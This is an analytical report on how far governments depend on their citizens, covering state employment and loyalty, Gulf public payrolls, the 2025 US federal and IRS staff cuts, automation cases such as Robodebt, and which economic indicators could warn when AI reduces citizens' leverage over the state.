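Citizens may still live on rents after moving to private jobs. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of citizens working in private firms rose from about 30,000 in 2021 to more than 150,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the government began fining firms that employed too few Emiratis and supplementing the salaries of Emiratis in private jobs. Some of these employees do work that firms would pay for anyway and others may have jobs only because of the quota, but the public share of employment falls in either case.

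### Do state jobs make people loyal?

In *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, the political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld (2020) used data on individual careers from 27 post-communist countries and found that, under autocracy, people with careers in the state sector were less supportive of democracy. The difference was largest among middle-class professionals. Scholars had long expected a growing middle class to demand democracy, but Russia's government became more autocratic in the 2000s while its middle class grew quickly. Rosenfeld had suspected that this had to do with who employed the middle class.

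Barnes (2024), in *The Autocratic Middle Class*, reviews the book that grew out of this research. Rosenfeld counts people as middle class if they have some higher education and a white-collar job. In the 2006 survey she used, middle-class people across the 27 countries favored democracy more than others did. But in the autocracies, this was true only of those who worked in the private sector.

Rosenfeld found good evidence that working for the state reduces people's support for democracy, rather than that state jobs attract people who already dislike it. She surveyed Russian undergraduates and found that those planning a state career supported democracy as much as those planning a private one. She also used a Ukrainian study that interviewed the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007, and found that their support for democracy fell after they joined the state sector, not before.

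State jobs also affected who protested. Rosenfeld's *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017) compares Russians surveyed at demonstrations against electoral fraud with the general population, adapting a method epidemiologists use to find the causes of a disease by comparing patients with healthy people. Professionals in the state sector were significantly less likely to protest, even after she allowed for their ideology. She estimates that there would have been another 90,000 protesters if they had turned out at the same rate as private-sector professionals.

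Rosenfeld explained the likely reasons in an interview with Kempf (2021), in *Middle Class Support for Autocracies Podcast #32*. Many state professionals have no other employer to move to. Belarus had no private hospitals as recently as 2016, and in Russia about 6.5 percent of hospitals were private. A new government might also replace state employees with its own supporters, or enforce the law against the bribes many of them live on.

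In the game described earlier, a Belarusian surgeon's work may be worth a great deal to the government (a high L), but she cannot credibly threaten to withdraw it if no one else in the country can employ her (E is zero or less). The government can therefore need her badly and still ignore her. Classifying public employees as either needed staff or paid-off citizens misses this possibility, that public employment can reduce citizens' leverage even when their work is essential.

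The Conversation (2019) reports a Russian survey in which 68 percent of state employees and 69 percent of private employees wanted the state to have more power over the economy and politics. Support for moral censorship of the media was also similar, at 66 and 63 percent. State employees were more likely to trust the president, by 73 to 64 percent. These are simple percentages, and they measure opinions on state power rather than willingness to protest, so they do not refute Rosenfeld. But they suggest that by 2019 private employees in Russia did not necessarily hold liberal views.

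State employees' loyalty also depends on the government's ability to keep paying them. Rosenfeld notes that they know whom to blame when their living standards fall, though she expects them to want a more generous autocrat rather than a democracy. Young people who cannot get a state job may be even angrier. She cites a survey from before the Arab uprisings in which half of young people in the region hoped for a state job, and thinks their disappointment helped cause the protests.

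All of this concerns autocracies, mostly post-communist ones. A Danish nurse also works for the state, but her job does not depend on the ruling party staying in power.

### Is the work needed?

Four questions help to distinguish staff the state needs from citizens it is paying to keep content:

| Question | If the state needs the staff | If it is distributing rents |
|---|---|---|
| Does output fall when staff leave? | Yes, or backlogs grow | Hardly |
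| How does their pay compare with private pay? | Close to the market rate | Well above it |
| Who does the essential work? | The staff themselves | Foreigners, contractors or a few specialists |
| What does hiring follow? | The amount of work | Oil income, elections or the number of young citizens |

Wage statistics can be misleading on their own. In much of the former Soviet Union, public employees officially earn less than private ones, but Rosenfeld points out that bribes often make up the difference or more. A public job can therefore carry a large rent that doesn't appear in the statistics.

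A typical Kuwaiti ministry looks more like a way of distributing rents. Its staff earn far more than private firms would pay them, and the IMF finds that promotion depends on length of service rather than performance. Despite the high wage bill, Kuwait does worse than its neighbors on measures of government effectiveness. In 2020 it closed most government offices for more than three months because of the pandemic and kept exporting oil. This is only weak evidence that the state could do without the staff, since many countries closed offices that year and a state can put off permits and court cases for a few months but not for years.

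Hiring in Kuwait does not follow oil income closely from year to year, because the government has large savings. By April 2026, war had halted all of the country's oil exports. The World Bank's *Kuwait* projected that GDP would shrink by 6.4 percent that year but that government consumption, which includes salaries, would grow by 0.3 percent. A better test than oil income would be whether the payroll grows with the number of young citizens looking for work or with the services the ministry provides.

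Some of Kuwait's public employees are nonetheless indispensable. In April 2016 workers at the state oil companies went on strike over planned pay cuts, and production fell from almost 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. The strike ended after three days without winning the workers' demands, but it disrupted the government's main source of revenue. A national total of public employees doesn't distinguish oil technicians from underused clerks.

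Even when a ruler does not need the work his clerks do, their jobs are evidence that he needs them not to revolt. If he stopped fearing a revolt, he could cut these jobs without losing any output.

In the year to January 2026, 31,273 employees left the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. Counting new hires, the workforce shrank by 28 percent. A third of the agents who audit tax returns left.

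Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. But the IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, and CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion, down from $10 billion. Part of this decline was a management decision. Taxgirl (2026) notes that the division responsible for small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening audits in March 2025 because it did not know what resources it would have.

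The lost $3.5 billion is less than 0.1 percent of federal tax revenue, but most of the auditors' value lies in discouraging people from cheating. If fewer audits led taxpayers to pay just 1 percent less, the government would lose about $53 billion a year, 15 times as much. Losses could take several years to reach that level, as people gradually learned that they were unlikely to be caught. The IRS also relies on people it does not employ. Companies' payroll staff withhold income tax from wages, so a strike by them could hurt revenue sooner than a strike by auditors.

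IRS staffing has followed elections rather than rents. Congress voted extra money for enforcement in 2022, and audit and collection staff rose from 20,098 in 2023 to 27,217 in 2024. The number fell to 17,517 by January 2026, after a new president took office. Neither change is good evidence of how many auditors the country needed.

### Why did the US government shrink?

The cuts at the IRS were part of a much larger reduction. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's auditors, found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined. The agencies' total workforce fell by more than 11 percent. OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026), from the government's personnel office, puts the decline at 258,108 between January 20, 2025 and September 2026, though some defense data are incomplete.

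The Washington Times (2026) gives a larger figure, 352,000, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That series also includes the Postal Service, so its totals aren't directly comparable with OPM's. By the same count, the federal workforce is the smallest since 1966, when the country had about 197 million people, compared with more than 340 million today. Most of the decline relative to population therefore happened long before AI could have caused it, as contractors and state governments took on more of the work.

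A drop in headcount can have at least three causes, which imply different things about a state's dependence on people:

| | Political cut | Outsourcing | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that disappear | Those in programs that leaders dislike, or of people who accept a buyout | Those that a contractor takes over | Those that software can do |
| Output | Falls, or backlogs grow | Stays about the same | Stays the same or rises |
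| Spending on contractors | Changes little | Rises | Changes little, apart from software |
| Afterwards | The agency may have to rehire | Contracts replace salaries | Posts stay empty |

The 2025 cuts to the US federal workforce were mainly political. GAO attributes the agencies' steps to reduce staff to presidential directives, and the size of the cuts varied with the administration's priorities. Homeland Security lost only about 1 percent of its staff, while the Department of Education, which the president had promised to close, lost more than 45 percent. OPM counts 141,084 people who accepted an offer to resign and stay on full pay for several months, and those who volunteered to leave were not necessarily the ones whose work a machine can do.

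The IRS soon needed people again. TIGTA reports that the IRS invited back 1,262 of those who had accepted the offer, and 422 returned. It also hired 2,238 people, including some existing employees, to answer taxpayers' calls. That still left too few staff for the 2026 filing season, so the IRS moved another 1,173 employees to taxpayer services against their will. More than half of them held senior grades and kept their salaries while doing much more junior work. The IRS needed senior staff to answer phones, so software had not taken over that work.

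Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the lost IRS staff, according to FedScoop. GAO later found that several IRS units had cut the people who supported the agency's AI work, leaving skills gaps that could hold the technology back. The IRS's IT department lost 29 percent of its staff. According to The Accountant, officials expect technology to allow investigations with fewer people but have not released a comprehensive plan.

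Outsourcing is harder to rule out, because the workforce figures GAO collected exclude contractors. Researchers would have to check whether an agency's spending on contracts rose as its payroll shrank. A state that outsources still needs people who can object or leak. Edward Snowden was working for a contractor when he revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013.

### Automation with a stable headcount

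Clear cases of governments replacing large numbers of civil servants with AI are hard to find, but older software has already taken over some decisions without an obvious fall in staff. In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began using a program, later known as Robodebt, to compare the income benefit recipients reported with averages from their tax records. Officials had previously checked the discrepancies and pursued about 20,000 cases a year. The program sent up to 20,000 notices a week, and many of the debts were wrong because people's earnings varied from one fortnight to the next.

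Frontline staff warned their managers about Robodebt, but notices no longer required their agreement. The government stopped the practice in 2019, after a legal challenge, and promised the following year to refund A$721 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but it shows how an agency can keep its employees while removing their chance to refuse.

The IRS also collects money with little human work. Its collection revenue rose by 17 percent between 2023 and 2025, largely because it resumed sending automated letters to people who owed tax, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Total enforcement revenue rose by another 12 percent in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, Treasury officials told Reuters (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Audits can take years to produce revenue, so some of this money may come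 from work employees did before they left.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 employees who decide a million claims a year. New software then decides 600,000 of those claims, and managers move the staff it replaces to appeals, phone calls and checking, so the office still has 1,000 employees. Before the change, a strike by all of them would have stopped every decision. Now the software would keep deciding claims during a strike, at a rate of 600,000 a year, at least until it needed repairs.

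The headcount could stay high for years, because governments find it hard to dismiss people. Courts cancelled about 1,600 layoffs at the IRS in 2025. If the benefits office cut staff only by not replacing the 5 percent who retire each year, it would take about 18 years to shrink by 60 percent. In a Gulf ministry, the headcount might never fall. If the jobs exist to distribute rents, the government could automate the little essential work that citizens do there and keep paying them.

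A more useful statistic would be the smallest number of people who could keep a service running for a month. American agencies publish something similar in their plans for government shutdowns. During the shutdown of October and November 2025, the IRS sent home almost half of its staff. The plans follow legal rules about which work may continue without a budget, so they are only a rough guide to which work matters. But an agency could estimate the minimum staff it needs in practice every year, and count how many decisions its software makes without a person's approval. If the minimum fell from 50 to 10 percent of staff while the payroll stayed the same, most employees could no longer stop the agency by striking.

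## How early would each indicator give warning?

Public employment can give warning very late, because an office that could run on a tenth of its staff may keep everyone on the payroll for years. Every other indicator also lags, partly because wages, taxes and staffing take time to respond to automation and partly because statisticians take time to publish the figures.

### How old are the figures?

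| Indicator | How often it appears | Delay before the first figure | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor share | Quarterly | Up to 40 days | Two revisions within about three months, then yearly updates |
| OECD tax data | Yearly | About 11 months | Final figures a year later |
| Government Revenue Dataset | Irregularly | About 23 months | New sources can change past years |
| NATO spending by category | At least yearly | None, because estimates appear before the year ends | Actual spending replaces estimates |
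| UN police numbers | Yearly, with gaps | Usually more than a year | Countries change whom they count |
| US public employment | Monthly | About a week | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly one |

Labor share figures appear quickly, but the first ones are rough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the schedule for the business series in *Sources and footnotes for tables*. The whole-economy series takes longer. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) appeared on December 3, about nine weeks after the quarter ended. Data on benefits such as health insurance typically arrive once a year, so officials extrapolate them in the meantime, according to *Estimating the U.S. labor share*.

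Officials update their estimates of pay with employers' payroll records about five months after each quarter. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found that this update changed the annualized growth rate of pay by 2.9 percentage points on average between 1999 and 2022. When all later updates are included, the average change was 3.1 points for pay and 16.6 points for corporate profits. An error of 3.1 points in the annual rate is about 0.8 percent of one quarter's pay, which moves the labor share by 0.4 points if workers receive 53 percent of output.

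The revision to the labor share for early 2026 was exactly that size. Most of it came from the previous quarter, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, First Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) cut the growth of hourly pay from 6.3 to 3.7 percent. The share then fell from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in one quarter, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). That 0.9-point drop is more than twice the usual revision, so it is probably real, whatever caused it.

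Tax data take much longer to appear. The OECD published preliminary figures for 2024 in December 2025, and only for 36 of its 38 members. Its Asia-Pacific report of June 2026 still used a 2023 figure for Japan. According to Orbitax, the corporate tax statistics released in July 2026 were also for 2023.

The Government Revenue Dataset is slower still. UNU-WIDER's *GRD 2022 update* ran only to 2020 or 2021, and in October 2025 ICTD still offered the 2023 version. UNU-WIDER's *Frequently asked questions* notes that past figures can also change when a country recalculates its GDP. Nigeria raised its GDP estimate by 89 percent in 2014, which cut its ratio of tax to GDP almost in half. Tax reliance avoids this problem because it compares taxes with revenue instead of GDP. The IMF updates its *World Revenue Longitudinal Database* every year, and the 2026 update reached 2024.

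National data can come out much sooner than international data. The US Treasury reports every working day how much income and payroll tax employers have withheld from wages. England and Wales publish police numbers twice a year, about four months after the count.

Monthly figures on government jobs are the most current indicator, but they come from a survey that officials later check against payroll records. In 2025, a preliminary estimate from this check lowered the US job total by 911,000, the largest downward revision on record, Axios reports. That was only about 0.6 percent of all jobs. Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) suggested that the next revision might add jobs instead.

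Politics can also interfere with publication. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 after revisions showed weak job growth. Later that year, a 43-day government shutdown delayed the bureau's productivity and labor cost figures by two months, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. A government that wanted to hide its declining need for people could deliberately delay such figures or stop publishing them.

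### Two illustrative timelines

The following scenario uses invented numbers. In year 1, AI becomes able to do most office and security work. Employers and government agencies adopt it steadily over years 2 to 4. Citizens' leverage falls at the same rate, because during a strike a government can rely only on systems it has already installed. By the end of year 4, people in these jobs have no leverage left.

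Wages and taxes respond a year later. Labor's share of income falls from 54 to 36 percent over years 3 to 5, and the share of taxes that comes from labor also falls by 18 points. From year 2, agencies stop replacing the 5 percent of staff who retire each year, but they dismiss nobody.

In a slower version, adoption takes 20 years, from year 2 to year 21. The same 18-point falls are spread over years 3 to 22, and agencies shrink by 2 percent a year.

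An observer also has to decide how large a change counts as a warning. Employees' share of US income fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2014, and modern AI didn't cause that fall. So suppose she ignores falls of less than 4.5 points in labor's share of income or taxes. For staff numbers and military spending on personnel, suppose she waits for a drop of about 10 percent.

| Indicator | Warning with fast adoption | Leverage already lost | Warning with slow adoption | Leverage already lost |
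|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public employment | Start of year 4 | 65% | Start of year 7 | 25% |
| Labor share | Early year 4 | 70% | Spring of year 8 | 30% |
| Military spending on personnel | Middle of year 4 | 85% | Middle of year 7 | 30% |
| Police numbers | End of year 5 | 100% | End of year 8 | 35% |
| Labor's share of taxes (OECD) | End of year 5 | 100% | End of year 9 | 40% |
| Labor's share of taxes (Government Revenue Dataset) | End of year 6 | 100% | End of year 10 | 45% |

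If AI adoption is fast, no indicator gives warning before citizens start to lose leverage. Public employment, the labor share and military spending give warning while that leverage is disappearing, and the other three only afterwards. Tax reliance might never give warning, because taxes on AI companies' profits would keep it high.

Faster publication would help with taxes but not much with the labor share. Even if statisticians could measure the labor share instantly, the warning would come in October of year 3, when citizens would already have lost almost 60 percent of their leverage. Most of the delay comes from waiting for wages to respond. The observer could instead react to a fall of one point, which would bring the warning forward to August of year 3. But the US labor share fell by nearly that much in one quarter of 2026, so she would raise many false alarms.

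With slow adoption, every indicator gives warning while citizens still have more than half of their leverage, and a two-year publication delay hardly matters. Interpreting the warning is much harder. Labor's share of income would fall by 0.9 points a year, compared with a little over half a point a year in the United States since 2022. Economists already disagree about what caused the recent decline, and could easily still disagree in year 8. An aging population, a recession or a change of government could also produce falls of this size over several years.

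### Governments may act early or late

A government can change how it treats people before it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment," in which companies and individuals stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace, and governments could reason the same way. A child who starts school this year will begin work in about 15 years. If a finance ministry expects AI to be doing most work by then, it loses its financial reason to fund her schooling now, even though taxes on workers like her parents still pay for most of the budget.

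Governments have acted on expected income and expected automation before. Philip II borrowed against silver that had not yet arrived, and in 2025 the US Treasury secretary counted on an AI boom to make up for lost staff at the tax agency. Expectations can be wrong, and a ruler who neglects people too early may still need them.

Citizens can also act before they lose their leverage. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, when AI could not yet replace most of them. If voters and unions did this on a larger scale, a government might make its biggest concessions shortly before it stopped needing people. An observer who judged citizens' leverage by those concessions would think it was growing.

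An indicator could also detect declining dependence correctly but seem wrong for a generation because no political effects had appeared. Judges, parties and voters can go on restraining a government that no longer has a financial reason to restrain itself. Norway has stayed democratic through decades of oil income, and Ireland through a decade of heavy reliance on a few companies' taxes.

### False alarms and missed alarms

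Some apparent shifts of income from labor to capital have disappeared after statisticians revised the data. Truthout's *Revised Profit Data Are Good News but Don't Reverse Decades of Wage Stagnation* describes a period of low unemployment when companies seemed to be gaining income at workers' expense. The revised figures showed that workers were not losing income to companies and were even recovering some of what they had lost in the last recession.

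A change of method can have a larger effect. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed over four-fifths of self-employment income to labor until 2001, and only about half afterwards. The Tax Foundation puts the income of unincorporated businesses at 9.1 percent of net national income. Moving three-tenths of that from labor to capital lowers labor's share by 2.7 percentage points without changing anyone's pay. The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank with an interest in playing down the decline, but the arithmetic is correct. Observers can avoid mistaking a change of method for a real decline by recalculating earlier years with the new method.

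Initial figures can also hide a real decline until they are revised. Axios' *New data helps solves U.S. economic growth puzzle* (2022) describes new data showing that pay had grown more slowly than officials first reported. Because these errors go in both directions, an observer cannot correct for them by always assuming that the first figure is too low.

Even a good indicator will give mostly false alarms if few governments are becoming independent of their citizens. Suppose this is happening in 2 of 100 countries. If an indicator flags both of them and 10 of the other 98, only one alarm in six is correct. Counting only the countries that two indicators flag would remove some false alarms, but not those where the same cause affects both indicators. A surge in corporate profits, for example, can reduce labor's share of both income and taxes.

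There are too few past cases to measure reliably how often these indicators are right. No government has yet used AI to stop needing most of its people. Oil states are the closest precedent, but their rulers still needed soldiers and officials. Prichard and colleagues had only 16 cases of a democracy becoming an autocracy to study. Many oil states also became rich at the same time, when prices jumped in 1973 and 1974, so they are not fully independent tests.

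With so few cases, a perfect record would prove little. An indicator that detects only 37 percent of real changes has a 5 percent chance of detecting all three changes in a sample of three. Researchers also tend to study countries where they already know that accountability declined, and they can choose the indicator that would have predicted it. For a fair test, they would have to choose the indicator and the warning level in advance, then wait for new cases.

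### Testing replaceability directly

Earlier warning would have to come from evidence of what a government could do without people, even if it still employs them. The most direct test is to run a service without its usual staff. In exercises with the Maven targeting system, for instance, a small team did the work of a much larger one. Such a result could appear in year 1 or 2 of the fast scenario, before any of the official series changed. But these are exercises under favorable conditions, and armies do not have to publish the ones that fail.

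The 2025 US shutdown showed that the government still needed many of its workers. Aviation officials ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports because too few controllers were coming to work. The country has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because nobody carried out the survey. This evidence is imperfect, since the law forbids some work during a shutdown even if software could do it.

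Strikes are a better test because workers, not managers, choose the moment. A simple measure would be:

Disruption rate = 100 × output lost during the strike ÷ output the strikers normally produce

Suppose striking clerks normally decide 10,000 claims a week, and software and managers decide 7,000 a week during the strike, so the disruption rate is 30 percent. If the rate was 90 percent in a strike five years earlier, the clerks have lost most of their leverage, even if the office has not cut any jobs. The two strikes have to be of similar length, because many services can get through a few days by delaying work.

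Line 1 of the Paris metro had drivers until 2012, when it became fully automatic. During the long strike against pension reform that began in December 2019, most lines closed or ran only at rush hour, but the two driverless lines kept running. Passengers could see that drivers could no longer stop Line 1 by striking, even though the operator still employed thousands of drivers on other lines.

Automation can also leave a few people with a great deal of power. Rotterdam has some of the most automated container terminals in the world, but workers still fasten and release the containers on ships by hand. A strike by several hundred of them in October 2025 nearly halted the handling of container ships for several days. Strikes can therefore reveal continued dependence on workers even when headcounts are falling.

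A strike can fail even when machines have not replaced people. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors, military controllers and non-striking colleagues kept most flights going. A fall in the number of strikes is also weak evidence by itself, since workers may stay on the job because they expect to lose or because employers have already met their demands.

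Laws that create new non-tax income can pass well before the money arrives. Norway passed the law creating its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. Observers could likewise track laws that give governments shares in AI companies or a cut of their sales. The United States already has examples of both, but they bring in very little, and most such bills will probably never pass. Recording the most each law could raise, as a share of government revenue, would keep a symbolic fee from counting as much as a large public stake.

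Observers could also track how often governments give way to taxpayers. France canceled a planned fuel tax increase in December 2018 after the yellow vest protests, and Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in June 2024 after protesters stormed parliament. These cases show that taxpayers can still force concessions, but two well-known successes don't reveal a trend. Researchers would also need to record failed protests and compare protests of similar size, since a government may concede less often only because fewer people turn out. This indicator would probably give the latest warning of the four, unless a government stopped making concessions because it expected AI to replace its taxpayers.
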